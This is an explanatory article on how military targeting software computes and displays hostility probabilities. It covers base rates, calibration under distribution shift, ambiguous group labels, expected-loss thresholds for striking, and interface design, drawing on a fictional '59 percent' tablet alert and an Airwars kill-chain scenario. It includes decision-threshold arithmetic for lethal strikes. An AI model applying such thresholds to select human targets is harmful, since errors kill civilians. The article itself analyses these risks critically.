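# Probabilistic hostility labels in military targeting software

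## What a hostility probability is and how software computes one

A hostility probability is an estimate of how likely it is that a person or group is hostile, meaning roughly an enemy who may attack. Military software computes it from camera footage, radar returns and intelligence reports. The result appears on an operator's tablet or command screen as a hostility label, which can be a percentage, a score, a filled bar or a coloured symbol. Operators use these labels for combat identification, which means deciding whether something on a sensor is friendly, neutral or enemy. The software can mistakenly label a harmless person hostile (a false alarm) or a hostile person harmless (a miss). In a much-cited fictional example, War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a soldier's tablet gives three men a 59 percent chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance.

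Software that shows a label and leaves the decision to a human is a decision-support system. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lethal action can follow immediately when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software leads to harm only if a person acts on it.

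The same classifier could be used for decision support, with its 59 percent shown on a screen, or in an autonomous weapon, with a score above some threshold triggering the weapon's release. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the US definitions depend on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication, and that no definition has international agreement. The distinction can also blur in practice. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, can reduce the human to a passive approver. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports that revised US targeting principles describe future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets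 autonomously. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum that same month ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

### From sensor to screen

Armed forces publish little about how their fielded systems work, but the open literature describes a fairly standard sequence in which errors carry over from each stage to the next.

The software first has to detect objects. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, draws boxes around the objects in a video frame and gives each one a class name and a score. The class names are much cruder than "hostile". *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of footage from military sites in France and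 Norway. It used only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", with battle tanks in the same class as civilian cars. For objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels in footage from the air, no model reached 10 percent average precision, a measure that rewards finding every object and boxing it tightly with few false detections. For people who took up an area of at least 96 by 96 pixels, the best results passed 60 percent. None of the models had been trained on military footage, and strict scoring of the box edges lowered some results, so a purpose-built system should do better. But even a perfect detector of this type would report only that a person is there, and according to the study, a human operator would still have to judge the threat.

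Tracking then joins detections over time, so that a figure in one frame and a figure two seconds later count as the same man. Intelligence reports must also be matched, because a sighting at noon and a radio intercept at one o'clock may or may not concern the same group. The algorithm in *Robust Report Level Cluster-to-Track Fusion* assigns incoming reports to tracks and reconsiders the latest assignments whenever new intelligence arrives. Mistakes at this step are easy to overlook later. If two groups pass behind a building and the tracker swaps them, the software applies the evidence it gathered about each group to the other.

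The software extracts features, or measurable facts, from the track to use in its estimate. Some describe location, such as distance from a friendly unit or from a known enemy position. Others describe activity, such as digging, loitering or moving in a spaced-out file. Appearance features include clothing and long objects that could be weapons, though a shovel and a rifle can look alike when they span only a dozen pixels. All of these features are proxies, because hostility is a matter of allegiance and intent, which a camera can't record.

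A classifier turns the features into a score for each possible label. It learned how to score them from past examples that people marked as hostile or harmless, so in practice "hostile" means whatever those people meant by it. Their meaning might not match the legal test for who may be attacked.

Software often has to combine data from several sensors and reports about one group, which engineers call data fusion. *Uncertainty in Ontologies* (2011) describes its purpose as refining estimates and predictions, following a standard model from the US Joint Directors of Laboratories. Uncertainty comes from both the measurement errors of each source and the fusion itself, which has to weight the sources against each other. Some systems do this with ordinary probabilities and others with belief functions, a different arithmetic for uncertain evidence. With either method, fusion makes the reasoning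 harder to follow. In Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* (2021), the computer scientist Tarek Abdelzaher contrasts fusion software with the old round radar screen, where operators knew what a dot meant. With fused data, according to the article, an operator may not be able to tell why the system has labelled something a tank rather than a civilian, or how confident the system is.

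The last step is to display the probability. A designer decides whether 0.587 appears as "59%", a bar a little over half full, or an amber dot, and, if the display uses colours, at what threshold amber turns red. An operator who sees only the dot cannot tell whether the probability is 59 or 51 percent.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Suppose a detector raises an alert for 90 percent of the hostile groups it examines, and correctly raises none for 90 percent of the harmless ones. It has just raised an alert. How likely is it that this group is hostile? The tempting answer is 90 percent, but that is right only where half of all groups are hostile. The correct answer depends on the base rate, the share of groups in the area that are hostile before anyone examines a particular one. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

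$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{hostile}) \, P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{hostile}) \, P(\text{hostile}) + P(\text{alert} \mid \text{harmless}) \, P(\text{harmless})}$$

With a base rate of 14 percent, this comes to (0.9 × 0.14) / (0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.86), or 59 percent. It is easier to see with counts. Imagine 1,000 groups in each of three areas:

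| Base rate | Hostile groups that trigger an alert | Harmless groups that trigger an alert | Chance that a group with an alert is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16 percent |
| 14 percent | 126 of 140 | 86 of 860 | 59 percent |
| 40 percent | 360 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 86 percent |

Every row has the same detector and the same observation. Only the surroundings differ, and that difference changes the label from "probably harmless" to "very probably hostile".

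The rule is simpler when stated in odds. An alert is nine times as common among hostile groups as among harmless ones (90 percent versus 10 percent), so it multiplies the odds of hostility by nine, whatever they were before. For example, odds of 14 to 86 become 126 to 86.

Fusion software that treats overlapping sources as independent will produce labels that are too extreme, in either direction. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also raises an alert, the odds are multiplied by nine again and the label rises from 59 to 93 percent. But if the second sensor only repeats what the first one picked up, for example because both react to the same long object on a man's shoulder, it adds no evidence and the label should stay at 59 percent.

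Somebody also has to supply the base rate, and there is rarely one obvious figure. Perhaps 14 percent of groups across a district are hostile, but 2 percent on the road to the market and 40 percent near a known enemy position. The base rate for three men walking between the road and that position depends on how wide an area the analyst draws and whether the figure comes from this week or last year. If the software also uses location as a feature, it may count location twice, once in the base rate and once in the evidence.

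A classifier that learns from examples takes its base rate from the mix of cases in its training data, even if nobody chose that rate. Developers often make the mix more even than in the real world, because a classifier learns little about a class with few examples. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common and deliberate practice in medical scoring. A hostility classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless groups would give the alert in the example a probability of 90 percent, and the operator would see that figure unless it was corrected. To correct it for a setting where 14 percent of groups are hostile, one turns the 90 percent into odds of 9 to 1, multiplies by 14/86 and converts the result back to a probability, which is 59 percent.

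The correction is simple arithmetic, but it works only if the new base rate is known and hostile groups in the new place look the same as those in the old and differ only in how common they are. Some methods can estimate an unknown base rate from a batch of unlabelled cases. In a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that the estimate became less accurate as the distortion grew, but stayed far closer to the truth than no correction.

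Knowing the true base rate may not help if the evidence has changed. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a civilian study of software that classifies the risk of mass shootings, applied a classifier to a second data source and gave it the actual mix of cases there. The classifier still identified none of the highest-risk cases, because the features it relied on carried no usable information in the new data. A military force could have the same problem if its opponents change their clothes, routes or habits.

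### Raw scores and calibration

A hostility percentage can be read as a probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 59 of every 100 groups it labels 59 percent likely to be hostile turn out to be hostile. Calibration describes many labels together, so one group that proves harmless does not show that its 59 percent label was wrong.

Calibration alone does not make a label useful. Flores and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns the overall average to every case. In the 14 percent district, software that labeled every group "14%" would be perfectly calibrated but would give an operator no information about any particular group. They also observe that a yes-or-no decision needs accurate probabilities only near the threshold where the decision flips, which makes the task easier for an engineer who knows the threshold. But each operator may apply a different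 threshold to a hostility label, so the probabilities have to be accurate across a wide range.

A neural network does not produce calibrated probabilities by default. Its last step usually applies a formula called softmax to the raw scores $z$ for each label:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

With $T$ set to 1, as is usual, raw scores of 3 for "hostile" and 0 for "harmless" give 95 and 5 percent. These look like probabilities because they are positive and sum to one. Training brings them closer to observed frequencies, but only loosely and only for cases that resemble the training data.

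Engineers usually correct the percentages with temperature scaling. They take a fresh set of cases with known answers and find the value of $T$ at which the stated percentages best match the results. In the example, setting $T$ to 2 lowers the 95 percent to 82, while a value below 1 would raise it. Changing $T$ does not affect the order of the labels.

How much temperature scaling helps depends on the network. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. Older networks tended to be overconfident, as earlier research had found, while the newer ones gave confidence scores that were too low. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, classified 86.2 percent of images correctly, but its confidence scores differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points. Temperature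 scaling reduced that gap to 1.6 points. A developer with enough labelled cases can therefore largely correct the scores in familiar conditions.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Conditions in war seldom match those in the training data. Defense One's 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts a test that Major General Daniel Simpson described. An experimental target recogniser had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, though its stated confidence was 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data, and the article adds that the military often has plenty of imagery from one vantage point and very little from any other.

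Correcting the scores beforehand does not reliably prevent this. Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity and found that the usual corrections helped less as the images got worse. At the two most severe levels, every correction they tried on one newer network, EVA, made the scores less accurate. This happens because engineers tune a correction to particular conditions. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) explains that, for another type of network, the old temperature is wrong after a shift and no true labels are available to fit a new one.

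Newer methods try to make a network's confidence scores more reliable during training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports smaller calibration errors than most rival methods at every level of image corruption it tested. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a 40 percent reduction in one measure of calibration error on Camelyon17, a collection of medical tissue images. These gains were measured on civilian benchmarks for which the researchers had the correct answers. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists reliable uncertainty estimates among future tasks for radar target recognition.

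Conformal prediction replaces the single score with a set of labels. Engineers first measure, on held-out cases with known answers, how badly each true label fits the network's output. They choose a cut-off that 90 percent of the true labels meet. For a new case, the software lists every label that meets the cut-off. A hostility display built this way could show "hostile", "harmless" or "hostile or harmless", and the last is a warning that the evidence is inconclusive. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that the method works on top of any model and guarantees that the set contains the truth at a rate the user picks, such as 90 or 95 percent.

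The guarantee has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, a condition that *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) states for aerial images. Second, it is an average over all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a mixture in which one image in ten came from outside the familiar data. Every method reached 90 percent overall, but the standard one fell short on the images where the underlying classifier was unreliable, and the paper's own variants did better on those images. The average can mislead badly when hostile groups are rare. If 5 percent of groups were hostile, software that labeled every group harmless would satisfy a 90 percent guarantee and miss every hostile group.

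One might instead want the software to withhold a label from an unfamiliar object, but softmax cannot do this because its percentages must sum to 100 over the available labels. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) explains that the score is relative. It shows which known label fits best, and it can approach 100 percent even when none fits well. In the paper's tests on aircraft types, a stronger network raised the share of known aircraft that the system correctly identified and accepted from 10 to 50 percent. It also made a dangerous error more common, raising the share of unfamiliar aircraft accepted as a known type from 48 to 87 percent among those that received a confidence of at least 90 percent. Adding a check for whether a case resembles past examples of the proposed label reduced that figure to 7 percent. But at that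 setting the system also rejected about 70 percent of the aircraft it should have recognised, and an operator might well stop using a tool that withheld labels so often.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that this family of methods can be made reliable. They argue that uncertainty about which label applies differs from a case that fits none of the labels. A network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has whatever feature the network uses to tell the two apart. By the same logic, a classifier trained to tell fighters from farmers could confidently label a surveying team with tripods as one or the other. Conversely, an ordinary case can be ambiguous, and a system that treats ambiguity as unfamiliarity will reject it for the wrong reason.

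### Checking a label against the truth

All of these corrections need cases with known answers. A weather service learns every day whether it rained, but often no one ever learns whether a possible target was hostile.

Hostility probabilities are hard to check partly because some cases get more follow-up than others. A force may learn something about the people it captures, searches or kills, but it learns much less about those it lets pass, who will mostly have low labels. Nobody can then tell whether 20 in 100 people labeled "20 percent hostile" were hostile. Even when the force kills someone, the evidence may be under rubble or in territory it does not hold, and the force has an interest in finding that the person was hostile.

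Accounts of the 2026 war in Iran differ widely even about whether the places hit were military targets, though places are easier to examine than people's allegiances. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* contrasts a White House statement that all of the more than 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones with press reports of destroyed civilian facilities. A primary school in Minab was among the places hit, and more than 170 people died there.

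Developers can instead have analysts label recorded footage, but analysts disagree. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) studies calibration when each case has a distribution of human labels instead of a single right answer. Suppose seven analysts in ten call a group hostile. A system that learns to display 70 percent for such groups predicts how analysts would label them. If the analysts share a mistaken belief about how fighters dress, the system will match their labels perfectly and still be wrong about the people on the ground.

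Checking a label's accuracy also requires many cases. If 100 groups were labeled 59 percent and investigators somehow established the truth about every one, chance alone could put the share of hostile groups between about 49 and 69 percent, even if the label were accurate. Narrowing that range to three points either side of 59 would take roughly a thousand resolved cases for this one label, with conditions staying the same throughout. It seems unlikely that any force has such a record for people, and the public sources describe none.

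### Three meanings of one percentage

A "90%" on a screen could be any of three quantities, and an interface with room for only one number makes them easy to confuse.

A figure given as a hostility probability may be the probability that this group is hostile, given the evidence, or it may be the system's past accuracy, the share of earlier cases it got right. The detector in the worked example is 90 percent accurate in all three areas, yet the probability that a group with an alert is hostile is 16, 59 or 86 percent, depending on the area. Where 2 percent of groups are hostile, a detector that never raised an alert would be right 98 percent of the time but would miss every hostile group.

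Measured accuracy also depends on the conditions in which it was measured. A 2026 report in Air Force Times gives figures, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The last figure is the relevant one for an operator looking through fog. All three figures measure object recognition, so none of them gives the probability that a particular man is an enemy.

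The remaining possibility is the system's confidence in its own estimate, meaning how narrowly the evidence limits the probability. If intelligence officers know from months of observation that 14 percent of groups in an area are hostile, the 59 percent calculated after an alert is fairly reliable. If instead 14 percent was their best guess and the real figure could be anywhere from 2 to 40 percent, the screen still shows 59 percent, but the probability could be anywhere from 16 to 86 percent. Many systems confusingly display the softmax score as "confidence", although it measures how far one label outscores the others and can be high when there is little evidence. In the Air Force test, the recogniser reported 90 percent confidence in its answers, but its accuracy on the new sensor was 25 percent.

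The quality of the evidence behind a hostility probability affects what an operator should do next, but the number on the screen doesn't show it. If a figure of 59 percent is based on good knowledge of the area and a clear view of an ambiguous group, a second pass with the same camera will probably add little. If it is based on a guessed base rate and a blurred image, a closer look could raise or lower the probability a lot.

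## The 59 percent alert and the options it offers

The 59 percent alert comes from a short piece of fiction that opens an essay by Daniel Eichler, a US military pilot, and Ronald Thompson, a data engineer. They published the essay in War on the Rocks in early 2020. They were answering a call from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, for ideas on how the government could make people trust AI in national security.

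In the story, a reconnaissance soldier marching with his platoon stops, flips down the tablet on his chest and sends a pocket-sized drone down the trail. Fifteen minutes later the tablet vibrates. The drone has found the three men a kilometre ahead and approaching, and the software labels them 59 percent likely to be hostile. When the soldier taps the message, three options appear: investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a kinetic strike (an attack with weapons). The story stops before he chooses one.

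### The case for training

Eichler and Thompson expect soldiers to misread the number. Depending on temperament and experience, some will treat 59 percent as a coin toss and others as a certainty. Their main example is the 2016 US presidential election, in which forecasters gave Donald Trump about a 30 percent chance. Many people took this to mean that he could not win, and blamed the polls when he did. Yet many cancer patients would think a 30 percent chance of survival worth fighting for. Eichler and Thompson argue that soldiers who do not understand probability will either hand their decisions to the software or stop trusting it after its first apparent mistake.

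They therefore want the Pentagon to teach ordinary soldiers basic statistics and the psychology of bias, well before they have to use them in combat. They also want units to have "application translators", officers or sergeants who know computer science and statistics. A pilot with a hard technical question can ask an experienced mechanic, but contractors build and maintain most military software, so a soldier whose tablet behaves oddly has nobody to ask. A translator would fix problems, explain how an application reaches its results and report soldiers' experience to the developers. They also mention hedge funds, where performance coaches meet portfolio managers during both winning and losing streaks to look for biases.

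The essay contains no data on whether any of this works. The closest test of the training claim is an experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?* They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or under and had attended university. In most rounds, participants answered and then saw a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation could be wrong, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

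In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those shares include rounds in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets switched more often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they heard that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The public switched about equally often in both cases.

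This is roughly the behaviour that Eichler and Thompson hope for, but the experiment can't show that training produced it, because cadets differ from other young people in many ways and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets were also no more willing to accept good advice. Kahn and colleagues count 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's as rejections of correct AI advice. The cadets' figure is hard to interpret because it may include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice. Their total of 516 trials is about what all the easier AI rounds together would produce. More importantly for the tablet, the adviser named one answer without a percentage, so the experiment does not test how anyone reads "59 percent".

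Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in some of ChatGPT's suggestions. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on AI in health care, that group averaged 73.3 percent on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group. The trial does not show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. But even after 20 hours of instruction, and without the pressure of combat, trained professionals were still vulnerable to bad advice.

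The case for translators rests mostly on comparisons to a mechanic and a hedge fund's coach, but both of them can check their results. The mechanic can run the engine, and the coach can look up what each trade earned. A translator would seldom learn whether the men given a 59 percent label were hostile, and so would have little to coach from. A translator also couldn't help much on the trail, where three men a kilometre away would arrive in about twelve minutes at walking pace. The job makes more sense before a patrol, when a translator could ask the developers what their number describes.

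### What the 59 percent refers to

Even a soldier who had taken every class would have to guess what the 59 percent means, because the label applies to a group of three men and a probability for a group can have at least three meanings. It could be the chance that the group is an enemy unit, in which case the men are either all hostile or all harmless. It could be the chance that at least one of them is hostile. Or it could be each man's individual chance of being hostile.

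Suppose it means "at least one", and that each man's allegiance is independent of the others'. If each is hostile with probability $q$, the chance that none of them is hostile is $(1-q)^3$. This must equal 41 percent, so

$$q = 1 - \sqrt[3]{0.41} \approx 0.26$$

Each man is then only 26 percent likely to be hostile, and a strike on all three would almost certainly hit someone harmless.

| Meaning of "59 percent" | Chance that a given man is hostile | Chance that all three are hostile | Chance that at least one is harmless |
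|---|---|---|---|
| The men are all hostile or all harmless | 59 percent | 59 percent | 41 percent |
| At least one is hostile (independent men) | 26 percent | 2 percent | 98 percent |
| Each man separately (independent men) | 59 percent | 21 percent | 79 percent |

Men who walk together probably share an allegiance more often than strangers do, so full independence is unlikely, but they may not all be on the same side. If a fighter is walking with two hired porters, and the software gives a 59 percent probability that one of the three is a fighter without identifying him, the average probability for each man is about 20 percent. The tablet in the story shows 59 percent in all of these cases.

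The essay's explanation of the number is also ambiguous. Eichler and Thompson write that "59 times out of 100 the group will be deemed hostile", but a group can be deemed hostile without being hostile. In the earlier example of a district where 14 percent of groups are hostile, the detector would deem 212 of 1,000 groups hostile, and 86 of those would be harmless. If "deemed" refers instead to the platoon's later conclusion, the figure predicts the platoon's opinion, which the label itself may have influenced. Eichler and Thompson probably just meant "will be hostile", but a training course that taught their sentence word for word would teach soldiers the wrong definition.

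Their advice on adding local knowledge has a similar problem. They sensibly suggest that a soldier who has more context than the software, such as knowing what local fighters wear, might send the drone for a closer look. But the software has already used the men's appearance to reach 59 percent. The soldier should mentally raise that figure because of the men's clothing only if the software did not take what local fighters wear into account. Otherwise, he counts the same evidence twice. To tell, he needs a list of what went into the number, and the story mentions only location, activity and appearance.

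### From a probability to a decision

Even a well-defined 59 percent does not imply any particular action. That depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let $p$ be the probability that the group is hostile, $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm (here, striking a harmless group) and $C_M$ the cost of a miss (holding fire against a hostile one). Striking has an expected loss of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$ and holding has one of $p\,C_M$. The two are equal at the threshold

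$$p^* = \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

and striking has the lower expected loss only above it.

Suppose a commander considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss and assigns them losses of 9 and 1. The threshold for striking is then 9/10, or 90 percent. At 59 percent, the expected loss is 0.41 × 9 = 3.69 for striking and 0.59 × 1 = 0.59 for holding, so holding is better.

The soldier can also look again. Say the drone flies closer, and this second look is right 90 percent of the time for hostile and harmless groups alike, with errors independent of those in the first. Out of 100 groups with this label, 59 are hostile and 41 harmless. The second look confirms about 53 of the hostile groups and wrongly confirms about 4 of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a confirmed group is 93 percent likely to be hostile, just above the threshold, and an unconfirmed one 14 percent. If the soldier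 strikes only when the second look confirms the first, the expected loss is

$$0.41 \times 0.1 \times 9 + 0.59 \times 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

before the cost of delay. Looking again therefore beats holding as long as the delay costs less than about 0.16 on the same scale. For a platoon behind cover with twelve minutes to spare, the delay may cost very little. For one in the open, it may cost more than that.

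The weights of 9 and 1 are assumptions, and the best option depends on them. For an immediate strike at 59 percent to beat holding, a false alarm would have to be less than 1.44 times as bad as a miss, a view few commanders would state openly. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 95 percent, and even a confirmed group at 93 percent falls short of it. Even with weights of 9 and 1, a second look that was right less than about 86 percent of the time could not raise the probability above the 90 percent threshold.

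The formula is also not a legal test. It would permit a strike on people who are probably civilians if someone rated the harm of failing to strike a real enemy high enough, whereas the law of war has its own rule for cases of doubt.

The group ambiguity also affects the decision. Suppose the label means "at least one of three independent men is hostile", and the second look confirms it. The chance that at least one is hostile rises to 93 percent, but the chance for any particular man rises only from 26 to about 40 percent. A soldier who compared the 93 percent with a 90 percent threshold would approve an attack on three men, each of whom was more likely harmless than hostile.

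Misreading the 59 percent figure is dangerous when a soldier treats it as nearly certain. With a 90 percent threshold for striking, a soldier who mistakes it for a coin toss still makes the right choice between striking and holding.

### Buttons that are missing

In the worked example, the best action is to look again, the next best is to hold fire and the worst is to strike at once. The tablet has buttons for looking again and striking at once, but none for leaving the men alone, warning them, taking cover or moving the platoon off the trail.

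The soldier can do any of these without a button. He can close the tablet and tell his platoon leader. But a list of options suggests what kind of situation he is in, and all three options present the men as a target that someone must deal with. The alert already suggests a threat, since he sent the drone out "in search of threats" and the application warns him about what it found. Without a button to record his judgment, the software may also log only an unanswered alert if he decides that the men are farmers and puts the tablet away. The developers would then lose one of the few cases in which a person on the spot judged a group harmless.

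A warning would also be useful because the men's response would give the soldier new evidence. If they stop and show their hands, he learns something that no camera could see from the air. But a warning gives away the platoon's position, which will sometimes rule it out. The soldier and his leader should judge whether it does, and they are less likely to consider a warning if the menu doesn't offer it.

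The second option is to pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft. If the aircraft has a better camera and its crew form their own view, the soldier gets a second opinion. But if it is armed and the crew receive the track with "59 percent hostile" attached, he may have taken the first step towards a strike. He may expect the crew to check the men, when the crew assume he has already done so.

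The order of the options also matters. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) collects guidelines for makers of ordinary apps, including one that recommends ranking results to imply how confident the software is. Users of such apps learn to expect the best result at the top. If soldiers have the same habit, listing "Investigate further" first, as the story does, favours caution, while listing the strike first would favour attacking.

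Other guidelines in the collection also apply to the tablet. They warn that a confidence value alone may not help people understand a result, and advise designers to turn it into suggested actions and to vary what appears at different levels of confidence. This is harmless in a photo app, but on the tablet someone has to decide at what probability the strike button appears. If it appears at 50 percent or more, the formula above implies that its designer regards killing a harmless group as no worse than missing a hostile one. The designer may never have considered this, and the soldier would have no way of knowing that the button implies it. If the button appears at every probability, its presence carries no information, but an inexperienced user could take it as a sign that a strike is reasonable.

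Finally, some options take more work than others. Investigating means flying the drone back and interpreting its video, whereas passing the track on may take one tap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Labelling data differs greatly from patrolling, and a soldier has far stronger reasons to get it right, but he is also tired and short of time, so the effect may persist. A designer could reduce it by making every option equally quick to choose and preselecting none.

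Some evidence supports having people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and adds that explanations help only when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the West Point experiment, every cadet gave an answer before receiving any advice, which may partly explain why so few of them followed wrong advice. The soldier in the story reads "59 percent" before he sees the men, so he already has the label in mind when he observes them. A tablet could instead show him the video and ask for his own judgment before revealing the number, though this would take a few more seconds.

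### Four ways to present an ambiguous aircraft

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, consider a similar choice of display. In their example, a large, slow aircraft identifies itself as civilian but seems to be on a hostile approach. The enemy is known to fake such identification signals, and there is little time. They say the software could declare the aircraft hostile and lock a weapon on to it, declare it friendly and open a channel to warn it, offer a ranked list of recommendations, or display only the raw information.

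The first two hide the uncertainty. A rule in the program would turn an estimate of 59 percent into "hostile" or "friendly", and the crew would see only that label. A mistaken "friendly" still leads to a radio call, and the answer may reveal the mistake in time, but a mistaken "hostile" leads to a weapon lock. After that, only a crew member who doubts the label can prevent an attack on the aircraft.

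Feldman and colleagues warn against giving users a ranked list of options, even though it looks like the best way to keep a human in charge. Users may study the options the first few times, but if the right one is usually at the top, they will start to pick the top one automatically, especially under time pressure, and the human becomes a "rubber stamp". Feldman and colleagues base this argument on experience with trust in automation and do not test it. It is consistent with a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. By that logic, better software would make the list more dangerous on the rare occasions when its top entry is wrong.

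Showing only raw information avoids steering the crew, but it leaves them to interpret everything themselves, and people under stress can make serious mistakes even without a ranking to mislead them. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this and trusted their own mistaken judgment. A more assertive display might have saved the airliner, so less advice may not always be safer.

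Feldman and colleagues would keep the ranking but have people the user knows train the system for the current deployment. The user could trace a recommendation back to one of these "mentors" and know whose judgment they were relying on. They might also trust the list more than they should, because a colleague's reputation is weak evidence of how the software will handle an aircraft that the colleague never considered.

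The soldier's tablet mixes these designs. Unlike the first two, it shows the uncertainty, but it hides most of the raw information and adds a short list of options that may or may not be ranked. Nothing connects the 59 percent with any of the three options. Because the same software produces both, a soldier could easily assume it has rated all three as suitable at 59 percent.

### A score of seven and three minutes to check it

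In a more recent story, the person at the screen has to accept or reject the label itself. The story is *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a July 2026 interactive feature by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm in war, and the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation. The attack it describes is fictional and simplified, but its makers say advanced militaries already use the technology, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

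An army is watching a disused community centre in an enemy town when a mobile phone enters the area and sends a text message. The automatic translation contains the words "launching soon", which sets off an emergency procedure. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. Registration records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. The army's software scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, using call records, social media and facial recognition cameras. Christo scores seven, and the system classifies anyone who scores seven or higher as a member.

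The analyst must confirm or reject the alert within three minutes. The evidence includes Facebook posts that seem to support the opposing army, six calls to its members in two weeks and three trips near one of its bases. About 20 percent of Christo's Instagram followers and 30 percent of his Facebook connections belong to that army. The analyst skims some of the evidence, skips the rest and confirms the alert.

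Nothing in the story establishes that seven in ten people with a score of seven out of ten are fighters, although the score looks like 70 percent. If they were, the cut-off at seven would imply that wrongly classifying a civilian as a fighter is only about 2.3 times as bad as missing a fighter. The items of evidence also overlap. One brother in the opposing army could account for the calls, many of the online connections and the trips to the base. An analyst may take these three entries for independent reasons, and three minutes is too short to find out about the brother.

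In one story, the soldier can investigate but has no button for deciding that the men are harmless, while in the other, the analyst can reject the label but can't ask for more time or evidence. The analyst therefore has to accept or reject the label even if nobody can tell yet whether it is correct. Because the message mentions a launch, rejecting the label feels riskier for the analyst's own side. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that people are prone to accept such recommendations without corroborating the evidence. The story illustrates this view but cannot show how often it happens, because its writers decided what the analyst would do.

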